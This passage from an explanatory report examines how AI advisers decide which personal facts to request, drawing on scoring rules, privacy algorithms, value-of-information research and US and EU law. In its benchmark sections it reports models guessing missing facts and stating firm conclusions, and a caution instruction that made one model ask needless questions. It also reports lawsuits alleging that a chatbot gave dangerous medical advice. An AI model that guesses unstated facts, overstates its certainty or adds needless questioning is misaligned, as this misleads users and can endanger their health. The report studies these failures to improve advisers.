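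The best question depends on the scoring rule. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer European score, CHA2DS2-VA, which gives 2 points at age 75 or older and 1 point from 65 to 74. The threshold is still 2, so the 80-year-old reaches it on age alone and no longer needs to mention heart failure. For the person with hypertension, the useful question is now "Are you 65 or older?"

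The guideline also applied something close to the necessity test when it dropped sex from the score, which had previously given women an extra point. Rienstra and colleagues explain that female sex "does not contribute to decision making" because it changes the risk only in older patients, who should already be taking an anticoagulant (a blood thinner).

The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* argues that sex is still an important consideration. Lam and colleagues found that the scores with and without sex predicted strokes about equally well. But after adjustment for other risk factors, women among the 3,747 patients not taking anticoagulants had 1.86 times the men's rate of ischemic stroke over a year, with a wide confidence interval of 1.03 to 3.33. So an adviser can apply the necessity test correctly and still leave out a fact that matters if the medical rule it relies on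 is wrong.

### How much people could leave out

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, applied the same idea to automated decisions such as loans. In their example, a model scores each applicant on job, location and income, with each value scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

score = 1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

Suppose the lender approves a loan if the score is at least 0, and already knows each applicant's job. An applicant with a job value of 1.0 will score between 0 and 2, so the lender can approve the loan without asking anything else. An applicant with a job value of −0.9 could score anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. If this applicant reveals a location value of 1.0, the range narrows to between −1.9 and −0.9, and the lender can refuse the loan without learning the applicant's income.

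Tran and Fioretto built an algorithm that reveals one fact at a time and stops when the rest no longer matter. On standard datasets, people could reveal as little as 10% of their sensitive information without making the model less accurate. In a credit dataset, most people needed to reveal no more than two sensitive facts, and many needed to reveal none.

These savings are for models with a fixed list of inputs, and a chatbot has no such list. The algorithm also only reproduces the decision that the model would have made with all the facts. If that decision would have been bad advice, the person gets the same bad advice with more privacy. (For free text, *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looks for the least revealing prompt that still gets a useful reply.)

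### When many facts look like enough facts

A language model has to judge when it has enough information, unless the developer programs a stopping rule. In October 2026, *When to Stop Asking* reported that models tend to treat the number of relevant facts they have as a sign that they have enough. Watanabe and colleagues call this tendency "factor coverage bias."

The test used 15 medical scoring systems, with eight pairs of short cases for each, or 120 pairs in total. In each pair, one case gave enough information to decide and the other did not, though both were missing the same number of facts and were about equally long. The model had to pick the case that could be decided, so random guessing would be wrong half the time.

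The researchers then added a relevant fact to one case or the other, without changing whether that case was determinable or open. For example, they added "68-year-old" to the case about the person with hypertension. This lowers the highest possible score from 4 to 3, but the range still includes the threshold of 2. They also added irrelevant sentences of three lengths to one case or the other, to check whether models were just reacting to longer text. Including the original, each pair had nine versions, which made 1,080 pairs in total.

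| Model and reasoning setting | Errors with nothing added | Errors with a relevant fact added to the open case | Errors with a relevant fact added to the determinable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 34.2% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum | 1.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, none | 42.5% | 52.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 12.5% | 23.3% | 4.2% |

Without reasoning, both models did slightly worse than chance when the open case had the extra fact. Reasoning helped a lot, but Claude Opus 4.5 still made almost twice as many errors when the researchers added the fact to the open case. GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning went from two errors to six in 120 pairs, which is too few to tell whether the bias remains. When the models didn't reason, irrelevant text made them less likely to pick the longer case, so length alone can't explain the bias.

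The experiment shows that the bias exists but not what causes it. One likely cause is that the number of facts is usually a decent guide. Medical exam questions, for instance, generally include everything needed to answer them. Watanabe and colleagues point out that experts rarely write down the point at which they knew enough, so models have few examples to learn from.

Another likely reason is that models guess what they haven't been told. In *ClinDet-Bench*, an earlier test by the same team, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether single cases met a threshold, didn't meet it, or couldn't be decided from the facts given. In 102 of the 125 errors they analyzed (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and drawn a firm conclusion from it. A fuller description probably makes models more likely to guess this way, though neither study tested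 this.

Telling a model to be more cautious is only a partial fix. In *ClinDet-Bench*, an instruction to answer "Unable to determine" when uncertain raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on open cases from 73% to 86%, but lowered it on determinable cases from 81% to 62%. An adviser with the same kind of caution would ask unnecessary questions. Where a scoring rule exists, having ordinary software calculate the lowest and highest possible scores would be safer than relying on the model's impression.

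The pairs were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test conversations in which users give facts one at a time. If the bias carries over to such conversations, an adviser would stop asking questions too early with talkative users and keep questioning others who had already said enough.

### Weighing an answer against the cost of giving it

Determinability accounts for every possible value of a missing fact, however unlikely. This works for a score with five items, but almost no everyday health question is determinable, because some rare condition could always change the answer. An adviser that required determinability before answering would therefore keep asking for more facts indefinitely.

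Decision theory offers a less demanding rule based on the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer is expected to improve the decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to decide when an AI agent should ask a question. The agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. It subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking, and asks if the gain is greater than the burden of asking.

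Dong and colleagues count the user's time and effort as the downside of asking for a fact. For sensitive facts, the adviser should also count the expected harm or discomfort to the person from revealing them, including harm from later leaks and misuse.

The headache case shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose 3% of people who ask about headaches take a blood thinner. Ibuprofen is worth 1 to everyone else and −100 to them. A safe alternative is worth 0.9 to everybody. The adviser has three options:

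- Recommend ibuprofen to everyone without asking: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−100) = −2.03
- Recommend the alternative to everyone without asking: 0.9
- Ask, then recommend the alternative only to people on a blood thinner: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.997

The best option without asking is worth 0.9, so asking adds 0.097 per person. Asking is worthwhile only if the average loss from disclosure is smaller than that.

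If there were no safe alternative, the best option without asking would be to recommend nothing, which is worth 0. Asking would then be worth 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97, or ten times the gain in the first case. A safe default, meaning advice acceptable for every plausible value of the missing facts, therefore greatly reduces the need for data. A company that wants to collect less can start by looking for better defaults.

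Everyone who answers the question loses something by disclosing, but only some people benefit. Among 1,000 people, the 970 who don't take a blood thinner gain 0.1 each because they can have ibuprofen. The other 30 gain nothing, since the default was already safe for them, and they have the most to reveal. Suppose each person who answers no loses 0.02 and each who answers yes loses 1. The average loss is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.05, which is below the average gain of 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097. Under the rule, the AI should therefore ask, even though each of the 30 loses 1.

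Asking benefits different people if the adviser would otherwise recommend ibuprofen to everyone. It then raises the average from −2.03 to 0.997, and the entire gain goes to the 30 people on blood thinners. So a developer can't judge whether a question is worth asking without knowing what the adviser would do otherwise.

### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal

Many systems choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which can lead them to ask about facts that don't affect the advice. Under the invented numbers, learning whether someone takes a blood thinner provides only about 0.2 bits of information, because the answer is nearly always no, while learning whether they are a man or a woman provides about 1 bit. A system that maximized information about the person would therefore ask about gender first, even though gender doesn't affect the choice here.

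*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing questions. Its system, REVOIR, estimates how much an answer would improve the result and subtracts a penalty for asking, which the user can set. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences with about one-fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. It also did better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. So although reasoning helps models judge whether they have enough information, it may not make them more likely to ask for it.

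REVOIR often skipped the question when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. That makes sense when the mistake is a badly arranged kitchen, but not when it is recommending a painkiller that could cause a stomach bleed. Language models simulated the users, and neither REVOIR nor the system from Dong and colleagues was tested on people deciding whether to reveal something sensitive.

### Unknown probabilities and rare harms

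The adviser rarely knows the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate them, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may not be trustworthy.

With a safe default, moderate errors in estimating how common a fact is matter little. In the headache example, asking gains 0.099 if 1% of people take a blood thinner and 0.09 if 10% do. But a large error can be dangerous. If the adviser believed that only 1 person in 2,000 took a blood thinner, recommending ibuprofen to everyone would appear to be worth about 0.95, more than the safe default, and asking would appear to gain only 0.05. If disclosure counted as a loss of 0.06, the adviser would recommend ibuprofen without asking, and the real result would be −2.03 per person. A model that assumes "no other medicines" when nobody has mentioned any makes an extreme version of this mistake.

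A stopping rule based only on probability can fail even when the probabilities are right. Tran and Fioretto's algorithm stops asking for information once the chance that more would change the decision is small enough. If that chance could be as high as 5%, an adviser would recommend ibuprofen without asking, because ibuprofen is the right choice for 97% of people. Allowing a higher chance of failure also makes the privacy results look better. When the algorithm was allowed a chance of up to 10%, people had to reveal only about 5% of their sensitive features. Such a rule may be acceptable when all errors are about equally bad, but a health adviser has to consider how severe each error would be.

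### Facts that matter only in combination

Both value-of-information systems look one question ahead, so they can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose an adviser using CHADS2 knows that someone is under 75 and has had neither diabetes nor a stroke, but doesn't know about heart failure or hypertension. The score could be 0, 1 or 2. If each condition has a 20% chance and they are independent, there is a 4% chance that the person has both and is at high risk.

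Suppose also that the adviser would change its advice only if high risk were more likely than not. A yes to either question would raise the chance of high risk to only 20%, so neither answer could change the advice by itself. The one-step calculation therefore gives each question a value of zero, and the adviser stops asking, although asking both would identify everyone at high risk. The determinability test avoids this mistake because it covers all the missing facts together. An adviser with a short list of questions could also calculate the value of asking them in pairs.

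The privacy risk of a detail also depends on what else is disclosed, and it usually grows with each addition. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, studied which personal details a search engine should use. They found that each further detail typically improved the results less but made the person easier to identify. Knowing someone's gender barely helps to pick them out of a billion people, but it can be enough when only two candidates remain. Their algorithm first chose occupation as the most useful single detail, then dropped it because it was quite sensitive and added too little once other details had been chosen. An adviser should therefore reconsider its whole list of questions whenever it adds one.

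### Who sets the disclosure cost

The calculation requires a number for the harm of disclosure, and whoever chooses that number largely decides what the adviser will ask. A company that profits from data has a reason to set it too low. Officials who tell people never to share health information with a chatbot in effect set it so high that no question about their health could be worth answering.

Krause and Horvitz distributed a survey within Microsoft to estimate how much people mind sharing personal details, and received 1,451 responses. They asked how sensitive various details were and how much search would have to improve before people would share them. Respondents cared strongly about precision, such as whether they gave an age band or an exact birth date. But the survey described a low-risk situation in which the company would use the information for one search and then discard it. The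 same people might object much more to a chatbot company keeping their diagnosis.

An average can also be wrong for many individuals. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 people several scenarios, each with nine versions of a disclosure that varied in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the person. Acceptance varied noticeably between people and scenarios, and people who needed more privacy were more cautious about identifying information. The scenarios involved sharing information with other people, not asking an AI for advice, so an adviser can't use the results directly to measure how much a user would mind a disclosure.

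The person a disclosure would harm has the best claim to decide how much weight that harm gets, and REVOIR shows that a system can accept a weight set by the user. But few people could say whether revealing a prescription should have a weight of 0.05 or 0.5. A developer could instead let users mark some subjects as private and warn them when leaving one out might make the advice unsafe. How the adviser words that warning affects what people choose to reveal.

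## What the law lets an adviser collect and what it requires

The law may bar an adviser from collecting a fact even if it passes the necessity test. Financial law also requires advisers to collect facts their clients might prefer to keep private. Which rules apply depends on who runs the adviser, where its users live and what purpose its maker claims for it. A general chatbot can give the same advice as a pharmacist or a broker without falling under the rules for either.

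### What European law limits

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to companies in any line of business, so it covers an AI adviser with users in the EU even outside healthcare. Its minimization principle limits data to what the purpose requires, which doesn't stop an adviser on painkillers from asking about blood thinners. The company must also be able to show that it complies. A list of the adviser's questions, with the recommendation each answer could change, would be good evidence.

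The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If an adviser stored "takes no other medicines" last year and the user has since started warfarin, that answer is now false and dangerous. The company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The simplest way to comply is probably to ask again before naming a drug, or not to store the answer at all.

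Health data have stronger protection. Article 9, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, prohibits organizations from processing "data concerning health" unless one of ten exceptions applies. Two of them matter most to an AI adviser:

- The person has given explicit consent for a specified purpose.
- The data are necessary for medical diagnosis or treatment, and whoever handles them has a duty of professional secrecy.

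A hospital can often use the second exception. A general chatbot company usually needs explicit consent instead, because its staff have no such duty. Another exception protects people's vital interests, but it covers only those who are physically or legally unable to consent. It wouldn't let a chatbot search a conscious user's records for warfarin after the user had refused.

A statement like "I take warfarin" almost certainly counts as health data. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Lindenapotheke, a case about an online pharmacy, that even orders for non-prescription medicines are health data. Income, savings and debts are not on the GDPR's Article 9 list of specially protected data, so a financial adviser can ask about them under the ordinary rules.

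Two lesser-known GDPR provisions suit a careful adviser. When a company collects data from someone, it must explain whether they have to provide it and the "possible consequences of failure to provide such data". For a painkiller adviser asking about warfarin, the main consequence is a possible stomach bleed, and the company can explain that when it asks, although the drafters probably had refusals of service in mind. Article 11 relieves a company of any duty to collect identifying details solely to comply with the regulation, so an adviser that needs to know whether a user takes warfarin doesn't have to find out who the user is.

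The rules on consent also distinguish between needed and unneeded facts. To judge whether someone consented freely, a regulator must consider whether the company made its service conditional on data the service didn't require. An adviser could reasonably decline to name a painkiller for someone who won't say whether they take a blood thinner, but demanding a letter from their cardiologist would be much harder to justify.

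### The proposed exception for AI

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that includes a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council of European Dentists quotes the draft in CED (2026). Companies using the exception would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they found some anyway, they would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs.

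This exception would do little for an adviser that asks about health on purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that it concerns sensitive data that end up in an AI system although the system doesn't need them. A painkiller adviser needs to know whether a user takes warfarin, and asking would be pointless if a rule kept the answer out of the adviser's outputs. The exception could help with information that users volunteer, such as a relative's illness mentioned in passing.

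In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, welcomed the aim of the exception but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a system's life. The member states agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They added safeguards to the exception and kept the existing definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

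None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On November 19, a coalition that included the French human rights league LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The simplification of the AI Act that Parliament approved in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026) is a separate measure.

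### HIPAA's limit and its exemption for treatment

US health privacy law has its own version of data minimization. Organizations covered by HIPAA must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the health information they need for the purpose, according to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services. The main exemption covers disclosures to or requests by a healthcare provider for treatment. A hospital that refers a patient to a surgeon can therefore send the entire chart without checking whether the surgeon needs each page.

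Doctors usually send less than that anyway. In an interview with Harvard Law Today, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen gave the example of a patient with a new breast mass. The referring doctor sends the surgeon the imaging, the pathology and the relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. This protects the patient's privacy and shows the surgeon what to focus on. When a patient uploads a whole record to a chatbot, nobody has made that selection.

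According to HHS, the exemption covers disclosures between providers but not uses of the information inside a hospital, even for treatment. A hospital still has a lot of discretion over internal use. It can adopt a policy that gives doctors and nurses access to entire records, as long as the policy includes a justification.

HIPAA's minimum necessary rule doesn't restrict a hospital's AI tool from asking a patient about blood thinners. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the rule, which covers using information, disclosing it and requesting it from another organization subject to HIPAA. The rule matters more when the patient's answer goes to an outside software company, which is usually the hospital's contractor and not a provider treating the patient. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* warns that the hospital still needs a HIPAA contract with the vendor even when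 the purpose is treatment, and advises staff to enter only what the task reasonably needs.

Most consumer chatbots fall outside these rules because HIPAA applies only to certain organizations, even when others hold the same information. HHS's *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* lists health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and providers that conduct certain transactions electronically. Their contractors also have duties, but HHS has no authority over other private businesses. Experts told CyberScoop that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly not be covered.

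Connecting medical records to a consumer chatbot doesn't bring the chatbot under HIPAA. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis examined five health products that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched between January and March 2026, and found that none operated as a HIPAA-covered organization. HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy of a record, but not the copy the patient gives the chatbot. HIPAA can therefore apply to a model when a hospital rents it under the right contract, but not when a patient uses the same model at home.

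Some other rules still apply at home. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* cites state privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission's rules on reporting breaches of health data. Cohen adds fraud and contract law, but warns that companies can change their terms of service after people have shared their records.

### Maryland's strict necessity rule

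Most state privacy laws let a company collect sensitive data if the person consents. Maryland's statute, which Counsel Stack publishes, is stricter. It lets a company collect or process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to provide a specific product or service the consumer requested, and it bans the sale of such data. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* notes that consent does not override the necessity requirement.

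Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) attributes the rule to the view that limiting what companies collect protects people better than disclosures and consent forms do. Maryland's law took effect in October 2025 but doesn't apply to processing before April 1, 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024), so courts have had little time to interpret "strictly necessary".

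The interpretation could determine whether the adviser may ask about warfarin. If it would otherwise recommend ibuprofen to everyone, it plainly needs to ask. But if it could recommend acetaminophen to everyone as a safe default, asking adds only 0.097 per person in the earlier calculation, and a regulator could argue that such a small improvement doesn't make the question strictly necessary. The company could reply that the user requested the best painkiller for them personally. That reply is plausible, but accepting it would let a company collect more data simply by promising a more personal service.

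The rule is clearer about reuse. A company can answer a question about headaches without using the person's prescription to choose advertisements or train its next model, so a consent box probably wouldn't make those uses lawful in Maryland. Geoghegan and Winters (2025) recommend Maryland's law as a model in *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'*. They are privacy advocates, but their examples show what the law's ban on sales could prevent. Data brokers already sort people into marketing categories such as "frequent headaches" and "high blood pressure". The ban reduces the privacy risk of mentioning warfarin and leaves the adviser free to use the fact.

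Other states are less strict. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, lets a company collect health data either with consent or when the data is necessary for a service the person requested. *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) lists four states that passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2026: Oklahoma, Louisiana, Alabama and Vermont. Vermont's law requires privacy notices to state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal information to train large language models, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

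### When a financial adviser has to ask

Investment advisers in the EU have a suitability duty under a directive called MiFID II. Before recommending an investment, a firm must obtain the necessary information about three things:

- the client's knowledge and experience of that type of investment
- the client's financial situation, including ability to bear losses
- the client's objectives, including tolerance for risk

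The detailed rules are in the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/565. The financial information includes, where relevant, regular income, assets and regular commitments such as a mortgage. If the firm doesn't obtain the required information, it must not recommend anything. Firms also may not discourage clients from providing it. An investment adviser in Paris who told clients to keep their financial details to themselves, as New York tells chatbot users to do, could therefore be breaking the law.

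The duty covers only necessary information, and how much that is depends on the client and the product. A firm can generally rely on what clients tell it unless it knows, or should know, that the information is clearly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A client who conceals a large debt can therefore still get unsuitable advice, and the firm may not be at fault.

MiFID II requires less information when the firm isn't giving advice. If a client wants to buy a complex product without a recommendation, the firm asks only about the client's knowledge and experience. If the client won't answer, the firm must warn that it can't judge whether the product is appropriate, but it may then go ahead. For simple products that a client orders on their own initiative, the firm often doesn't have to ask anything. How much the firm must ask depends on how much the client is relying on it and how much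 damage a mistake could do. A health adviser could voluntarily adopt a similar scale, giving general information about headaches to anyone who asks but recommending a drug only if it knows what other medicines the person takes.

In 2023, the Commission proposed relaxing the rules further, so that independent advisers who recommended only simple, diversified and low-cost products would no longer have to ask about the client's knowledge and experience. Such products are the financial equivalent of a safe default, because an adviser needs fewer facts about the client when a product is acceptable for nearly everyone.

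The US rules are similar but leave more to judgment. Since June 2020, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. The profile includes age, other investments, tax status, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. An older suitability rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists much the same information and still applies to recommendations the newer rule doesn't cover. Registered investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, which the SEC interprets as requiring a reasonable inquiry into the client's circumstances.

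When a US customer refuses to answer a question, the broker has to decide whether the remaining facts are enough to support the recommendation, and may make it only if they are. This is closer than the European rule to a test of whether the missing fact could change the advice, but it also gives a broker who wants a commission more room to decide that it couldn't.

These duties already apply when software gives the advice. In 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, automated services that manage portfolios. It recommended that firms consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information, whether the questions are clear, and what happens when a client's answers contradict each other. A registered firm still has these duties if it uses a language model to run the questionnaire.

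### Learning a user's age

Lawmakers push chatbot companies to learn users' ages more often than any other personal fact. Age can also change medical advice. For example, doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with flu because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

Under the GDPR, a service that relies on consent needs a parent's permission for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. The service must make reasonable efforts to check that the permission came from a parent. In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows the user's age. A general service can therefore reduce its duties by not finding out how old its users are.

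Maryland's law bans companies from selling a consumer's personal data, or using it for targeted advertising, if they "knew or should have known" that the consumer was under 18. A company that ignores obvious signs of a user's age could therefore break the law even if it didn't know the user was a minor, though the law doesn't specify how much a company must do to find out.

Two California laws deal with users' ages in different ways. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take breaks and take measures against sexual content. The Digital Age Assurance Act, as passed in 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires operating systems to ask for an age or birth date at account setup. Apps then receive only one of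 four age brackets. This is good data minimization, since most advice depends on whether the user is a child, not on a date of birth.

Proposals in Congress go further. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would ban chatbot companions for minors. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would also require companies to verify the age of chatbot users, and a typed birth date wouldn't be enough. Adults would have to give up information about themselves, through an identity document or some other method, to prove that they weren't children. That could deter someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis because it feels anonymous.

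### When a chatbot becomes a medical device or an investment adviser

In both the US and the EU, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. An app sold to diagnose a disease or choose a treatment is probably a device. A general assistant that can answer similar medical questions has usually stayed outside device regulation if its maker doesn't offer it for those purposes.

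US law has an exemption for software that supports clinical decisions, but only if the software is for health professionals who can check the basis of a recommendation themselves. An adviser that tells patients which painkiller to take doesn't qualify. A separate exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration updated its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy.

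Christakis argues that connecting medical records creates most of the regulatory hurdles in Europe. It involves systematic processing of health data under Article 9 of the GDPR, may make the software a medical device, and probably puts it in the AI Act's high-risk class. All five products that Christakis examined launched only in the US. They had better privacy protections than ordinary chat, including promises not to train on health data, so Europeans missed out on those too. Christakis suggests that companies could have offered the protections everywhere first and added the connection to medical records later.

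Investment law distinguishes personal advice from general information. In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments that the firm either presents as suitable for the client or bases on the client's circumstances. "Shares carry more risk than bonds" is general information, but "with your income, you should buy this fund" looks like advice. In the US, the Investment Advisers Act covers people who are paid to advise others about securities, but it excludes publishers. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that this exclusion protected newsletters whose advice was impersonal. A paid chatbot that considers a user's finances looks less like a newsletter, but how either definition applies to a general assistant remains unsettled.

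These definitions give companies an incentive to keep chatbot replies generic, because a chatbot that asks about a user's circumstances and tailors its reply is more likely to be regulated. Yet when Kempermann and colleagues rated generic replies in light of the user's circumstances, the replies were least safe for the most vulnerable people. A company that avoids asking about users' circumstances for legal reasons may therefore be making its advice less safe.

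Some states have addressed mental health more directly. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A general chatbot can still respond to someone who is upset, but support may be hard to tell from therapy in a long conversation about a personal crisis.

### One missing fact under three regimes

Suppose the person with the headache is waiting for a heart procedure and expects to miss several months of work. They ask a US hospital's AI tool which painkiller to take, a licensed adviser in the EU whether to put their savings into a share fund, and a general chatbot in Maryland about both. They haven't told any of the three about the heart condition.

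| | What it may ask | What it must ask | If the person declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool, US | Anything relevant to care | No specific list under HIPAA, but good medical practice includes asking about other medicines | No automatic bar; the hospital must judge whether it can still advise safely |
| Licensed investment adviser, EU | Finances and plans; health details normally only with explicit consent | Experience, financial situation and objectives, as far as necessary | No recommendation if necessary information is missing |
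| General chatbot, Maryland | Health facts only if strictly necessary for the service requested | Usually nothing about health or finances | No specific rule; it may answer anyway |

The hospital tool has the easiest task because the patient's record may already list the warfarin, and hospital policy can let the tool read it. A patient who declines to answer may therefore have less privacy than they expect. If the record is incomplete, the hospital must still meet the ordinary standard of medical care, and a pharmacist can take over.

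The investment adviser needs to know that the client's income may fall and that they might have to withdraw the money within a year. The client can disclose both without mentioning their heart, so the adviser doesn't need the diagnosis. Leaving it out also avoids a legal complication, because the suitability duty gives the firm a legal basis for collecting ordinary financial data but isn't itself one of Article 9's exceptions for health data. If the client won't discuss their income or plans, the firm must not recommend an investment.

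The general chatbot has the fewest duties and faces both questions. It may lawfully ask about blood thinners if the answer is strictly necessary, and about income under the looser rule for ordinary personal data. But nothing in these regimes requires it to ask, and it can recommend ibuprofen and the share fund without knowing anything about the person. In the EU, the GDPR would still require its data to be adequate for the purpose, but that principle addresses bad advice only indirectly. The provider's main reasons to be careful are its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit.

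### The lawsuits of 2026

Lawsuits over AI medical advice have begun to reach the courts, though the claims are still allegations. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026 after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. The Seattle family whose relative had epilepsy sued in October, alleging dangerous and inaccurate advice. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued the same month, alleging that the chatbot harms children and that OpenAI deceived Iowans.

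None of these claims, as Tanatarova summarizes them, depends on missing context. The two medical cases concern the advice itself, and Iowa's case concerns children and deception. But missing facts could matter in the medical cases. If the woman in Seattle told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, the court might ask why the chatbot didn't use that information. If she didn't, the court might ask whether a reasonable company would have designed the chatbot to find out why she took the medicine before discussing how to stop taking it. OpenAI could then argue that a user who leaves out a diagnosis bears some of the responsibility.

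Privacy law would be a weak defense for failing to ask about a relevant health condition. The GDPR and Maryland's law both allow a service to ask for information it needs. A company that had invited users to connect their entire medical records would also struggle to argue that one question about epilepsy was too intrusive.

### Confidentiality and a privilege for chatbot conversations

Doctors and lawyers can ask sensitive questions partly because they have to keep the answers secret, but chatbot companies ask for the same facts without an equivalent duty. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer conversations by default and reserved the right to have people read them.

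Reformers have proposed two kinds of protection. A duty of confidentiality would limit what the company can do with a conversation, such as using it for advertising. A privilege would limit what a court can force someone to reveal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for something like a privilege in 2025, comparing conversations with an AI to those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

The safety argument for both is that people who fear exposure leave out facts that matter. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to disclose too much because they wrongly assume the conversation is private. Warnings don't solve this, because a company shifts the responsibility onto users when it invites them to confide in its product and then tells them not to share anything sensitive.

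The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It held that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege, patients would never make many of the statements that courts might want as evidence. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since millions of people already confide in them without a privilege. But the people with the most to lose, such as someone who fears that a diagnosis will come up in a custody dispute, may still hold back.

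Existing privileges also depend on who receives the communication. Therapists and lawyers have licenses, professional duties and regulators who can bar them from practice, and a chatbot has none of these. In February 2026, New York federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations.

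A broad privilege could hide evidence of crimes. It would also be hard to define, because people use the same chatbot, sometimes in the same conversation, to ask about a prescription, draft a contract and plan a holiday. Zweifel-Keegan points out that even a rule covering inputs and outputs might miss the intermediate text and stored memories a chatbot produces while it works. A privilege might also make it harder to prove that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, unless the law let injured users and their families waive it. If the company controlled the privilege, it could use it to protect itself.

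A duty of confidentiality avoids several of these problems because courts could still obtain evidence. Zweifel-Keegan describes the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law from the Consumer Federation of America that addresses the sale and sharing of conversations and their use for advertising and other unrelated purposes. Christakis proposes a "sealed mode" for sensitive topics, with no training or advertising, little human review, short retention and encryption that limits the company's own access. One objection is that staff sometimes need to read conversations to detect abuse or find out why an adviser failed. Christakis intends the mode to allow safety monitoring, but stronger encryption makes that monitoring harder.

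Lawmakers could start with a narrower duty. When a company asks for a sensitive fact in order to give advice, it would be allowed to use the answer only to give that advice and to check that the advice is safe. The person with the headache could then answer the question about warfarin without also agreeing to let the company train on the answer or use it to show them advertisements for heart medicine. European law already does something similar for medical treatment, where permission to process health data comes with a duty of secrecy.

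## Asking for the missing facts, and the alternatives to asking

An adviser may know which fact it needs and have the right to collect it, but still not get it. The person may not want to share it or may not realize that it matters, and many models never ask.

### Why people hold facts back

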